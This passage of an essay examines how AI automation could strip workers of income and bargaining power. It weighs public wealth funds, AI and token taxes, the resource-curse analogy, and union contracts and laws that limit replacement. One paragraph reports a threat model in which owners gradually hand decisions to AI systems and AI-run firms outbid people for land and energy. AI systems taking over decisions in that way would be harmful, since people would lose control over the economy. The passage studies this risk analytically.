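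That same month OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. It called the company's ideas "early and exploratory". A more definite proposal came in July, when the *Financial Times* reported that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give the US government 5% of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026), and it was unclear whether any other company would agree. That 5% comes to about $125 for each American, which would pay each person about $6 a year at a 5% return.

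Senator Bernie Sanders wants a share ten times as large. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would take half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reports Sanders's estimate that the fund would hold $7 trillion and pay every American $1,000 a year out of a 5% dividend. His arithmetic is correct, and on the same assumptions a 5% stake would pay each person about $100 a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been losing money, and unprofitable companies rarely pay dividends. Munis thinks the bill is unlikely to pass.

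The two plans also differ over control. Sanders's bill would give the government voting shares and seats on company boards, while supporters of voluntary donations have not settled whether the fund could vote (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*). Sanders chose a 50% stake so that the public could make decisions, but Altman told him that he wanted the public to own shares and could not support that figure (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*). In August Altman told a podcaster that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears*), though a 5% stake would give them very little control.

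A small government stake might even make AI companies harder to control. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever a safety rule delayed one of the company's products. Futurism's *Market Intelligence* objects that a wealth fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the fund to buy food, but less so if the fund also owns businesses in other industries, such as supermarkets and railways.

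Elon Musk told Rishi Sunak in 2023 that AI would bring a "universal high income" rather than a basic one, and in December 2025 he wrote that there would be no poverty and therefore no need to save. Paying $75,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost about $20 trillion, nearly two thirds of what the country now produces. If machines tripled output, the same payments would take a little over a fifth of it. A rich enough economy could therefore provide a high income for everyone, but the owners of the machines would have to give up that share every year, and Musk's promise includes no tax or fund that would make them do so.

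Other proposals would tax AI directly. Gooya News reports that Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend" funded by taxing the AI sector. The 3% tax on revenue that Dario Amodei suggested earlier would raise about $2.4 billion a year from Anthropic at its October run rate, or $7 per American. Even if AI companies' revenue equaled a fifth of the $18 trillion that Americans earn in wages, a 3% tax would give each person only a little over $300 a year. A dividend large enough to live on would need a much higher tax rate.

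*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Tokens are easy to count because AI companies already bill customers for them. But the tax would fall on a translator who uses AI to check a novel as well as on a firm that has dismissed its translators. A firm that ran a free model on its own computers might also avoid the tax.

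### Doctorow's unnecessariat

Doctorow thinks payments like these would leave people at the owners' mercy. In his column for The Nerve, he says the wealthy have always dreamed of turning the working class into a "precariat", people so insecure that they do as they are told. Full automation, he says, would make workers an "unnecessariat", people production does not need, whom the owners could get rid of, warehouse or ignore. The owners could keep the world running without other people, so everyone else would live "solely at their sufferance" and have to organise their lives around the owners' priorities.

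Doctorow believes this explains Altman's interest in a basic income that depends on biometric identification. Altman co-founded World, a company that scans people's irises to prove that each account belongs to a different person. In Doctorow's account, Altman imagines a state whose only purpose is to give people vouchers that they can spend only on services from Altman's robots.

Altman's published plan does not include such vouchers. In the 2021 essay, he proposes giving people dollars and shares, and says they could use the money however they needed or wanted. He came closer to vouchers in 2024, when he suggested a "universal basic compute" that would give everyone a slice of a future model's computing power, though he said people could sell it. Cash is safer than a voucher only if sellers compete. If one company owned nearly all the robots, its customers could spend their dollars freely,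 but the money would still go to that company.

Another passage in Altman's essay supports Doctorow better. Altman wanted to stop people from "consistently voting themselves more money", and proposed a constitutional amendment to fix the range within which the government could set the tax. The minimum rate would protect people who lived on the fund from cuts, but the maximum would stop them from voting for a larger share, however rich the owners became. They would also have no wages to bargain over.

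### Why being needed gives people power

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that owners want to dominate anyone. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they think the influence people have without intending it, because states and firms need them, may matter even more. A state that needs taxpayers and skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has a reason to keep ordinary families loyal. Firms need people as workers and customers.

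If machines supplied the labour, people would lose their influence as workers and have less as consumers. A strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters have hardly any money. Firms could also spend some of their gains from AI on lobbying, which would make it harder for governments to restore what people had lost. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while their wishes shaped less and less of what the economy produced. In a worse outcome, AI-run firms would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

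Doctorow expects the owners to stay in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose to a competitor that let AI systems decide. Owners could therefore hand over one decision after another until they no longer understood their own companies.

Luke Drago, the critic of Mechanize's determinism, and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and laundry because they needed their work. If AI did the programming, the companies would have no reason to pay for these perks, and governments would similarly have less reason to pay for schools.

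Drago and Laine compare this future with the resource curse, the tendency of countries that live on oil or minerals to do badly by their citizens. Taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. They would take it as a warning sign if rich countries began to get most of their money from a few AI companies. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay on which their series draws, argues that the main danger is people losing their leverage, rather than inequality between individuals. Giving everyone equal cheques would not restore that leverage.

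Incentives explain much of what governments do, but not all of it. Many governments pay for the lifelong care of severely disabled people who will never pay much tax. Compassion and a sense of justice also matter, though they have had to compete with other uses of public money even while most voters were workers.

### Voters, pensioners and oil states

The simplest reply is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Pensioners show how much power those votes can bring. US Social Security pays about $1.6 trillion a year to around 70 million people, most of them retired, and few politicians dare to cut it. If machines did all the work, nearly everyone would be in the same position, and a party that promised them an income could win by a landslide.

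Pensioners have other advantages, though. They paid into the system while they worked, and workers support it because they expect to grow old themselves. The tax that funds pensions is also easy to collect, because employers deduct it from wages. A population without wages would have to tax owners who could threaten to move their machines abroad.

Drago and Laine add that countries might fear falling behind rivals that shared less. How far a country fell behind would depend on what its owners would otherwise have done with the money. In the earlier example, $100 of machines makes $30 of goods a year, and the owners spend $15 on new machines and $15 on luxuries. If the government takes $5 and the owners cut back on luxuries, the economy still grows by 10% a year. If they buy fewer machines, growth falls to 5%, and after 20 years the country's economy is about 40% as large as that of a rival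 that kept growing at 10%. A tax on the owners' luxuries would therefore carry less risk of falling behind than a tax on machines.

Votes also matter only while the people who control the state accept the result. Generals who wanted to ignore an election have always needed soldiers to obey them. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolt much harder. A soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd would also matter less if weapons could fire without a soldier.

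Resource-rich countries have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, early childhood deaths fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. *The Intelligence Curse* takes these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. They think rulers share wealth when they fear losing power, and Oman's Sultan Qaboos had taken over during a rebellion.

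In arguing for a token tax, *Position* claims that most people in Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which these figures contradict for Oman. Drago and Laine's use of the Democratic Republic of Congo is also weak. They cite its $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but a government cannot hoard income from minerals still in the ground, and years of war would have impoverished the country anyway.

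Norway has done best. Its oil fund holds $2.1 trillion, about $375,000 per citizen, and now contributes more to the public budget than oil profits do, according to The Fulcrum. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This makes the "curse" less worrying for countries that are democratic now. But Norway still needs its workers, who pay a large part of its taxes, so it has never faced the situation that Drago and Laine fear.

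Qatar may be a closer comparison. Its citizens are about a tenth of its residents, and foreigners do most of the work. The state gives citizens free health care, free education and well-paid government jobs, although the economy could run without most of these citizens. They have very little say in how the royal family governs. People can therefore keep receiving income when the economy doesn't need their work, at least if they are a small group in a very rich country, but that income doesn't necessarily give them power.

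### Which remedies change income and which change bargaining power

A universal payment raises incomes but does little to strengthen a worker's bargaining position. The copywriter in the earlier example could earn $40,000 elsewhere and would settle with the agency for $42,500, because the agency could make $35,000 by using a chatbot instead. If the government paid every adult $13,500, the writer would have more money and might hold out for longer, but the agency could still make $35,000 with the chatbot.

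A tax on the chatbot would raise the writer's pay even if the agency never bought the chatbot. With a tax of $20,000 a year, the agency could make only $15,000 without the writer, so it would pay the writer up to $65,000, and the two would settle at $52,500. That is $10,000 more than the writer would earn without the tax, but the government would collect nothing. A tax that works this way raises no money for people who have already lost their jobs, so it could not fund a basic income.

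| Remedy | What it does for income | What it does for bargaining power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public payments | Gives everyone some income without work | A little, because people can wait for a better job | A later government can cut them |
| A 5% public shareholding | About $100 a year each, on Sanders's assumptions | Almost none | The government may protect the companies' profits |
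| A 50% shareholding with votes | About $1,000 a year each | Gives the public a say through the government it elects | Depends on how well that government represents people |
| Taxes on automation or AI use | Helps only if the government collects and shares the money | Strengthens workers whom a taxed machine could replace | Firms may hide automation or move abroad |
| Sectoral bargaining | Raises pay across an industry | Strengthens workers while employers need them | Loses force when machines can run the industry |

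In sectoral bargaining, unions and employers agree minimum terms for a whole industry instead of one company at a time. Such agreements cover nearly all employees in Austria. A sectoral agreement would help the owner of the translation agency who hated using AI but feared losing clients to a rival with lower prices, because the rival would have to follow the same rules. Falk and Tsoukalas expect firms to break their promise, but a sectoral agreement could turn it into a contract that a union could enforce. But a union's power comes from its members' ability to stop work, so it would have to win these terms before machines could do its members' jobs.

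### Contracts and laws that limit replacement

Hollywood's writers came close to sectoral bargaining in 2023 by negotiating with all the main studios at once. In *How the Writers Guild sunk AI's ship*, Doctorow argues that studios have no reason to buy expensive AI licences because the writers' contract stops them from using AI to pay writers less. He also argues that other workers could copy the strategy. The contract requires studios to tell writers when material the studios give them came from AI, and it leaves the union free to argue that studios may not train AI on its members' scripts.

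Another part of the contract limits replacement more directly by setting a minimum number of writers for many television series, which rises with the number of episodes. A studio therefore cannot give a whole season of one of those series to one writer and a chatbot. Television writing jobs still fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, according to the union. AI was probably not the main cause, because the strike took up part of that season and studios were making fewer series, which the staffing minimums do not prevent.

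Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won stronger terms in 2025. They had shown their power by closing ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. Their six-year contract keeps a ban on fully automated port terminals and ties the introduction of some new semi-automated cranes to extra hiring. Video-game performers, who ended a strike in July 2025, won a requirement that companies get their consent before using digital copies of their voices or bodies. But their contract does not stop a company from inventing a character that resembles nobody.

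Some governments have reserved particular jobs for people. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy and allowed licensed therapists to use AI only for supporting tasks such as scheduling. The same month, it required a qualified person to teach each community college course. Legislators defended these laws mainly as protection for patients and students. That rationale makes the laws easier to pass, but it does little to protect the jobs of accountants or warehouse workers.

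Chinese labour law has protected some workers dismissed because of AI. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a map-data worker whose employer had automated the job. The arbitrators found that the employer had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not cite unforeseeable circumstances as grounds for ending the contract. A ruling like this makes dismissal more expensive, but it doesn't oblige the company to replace anyone who resigns. Amazon could comply with it and still avoid hiring 600,000 people. The writers' minimum staffing and the dockworkers' crane rules, by contrast, also protect people who have yet to be hired.
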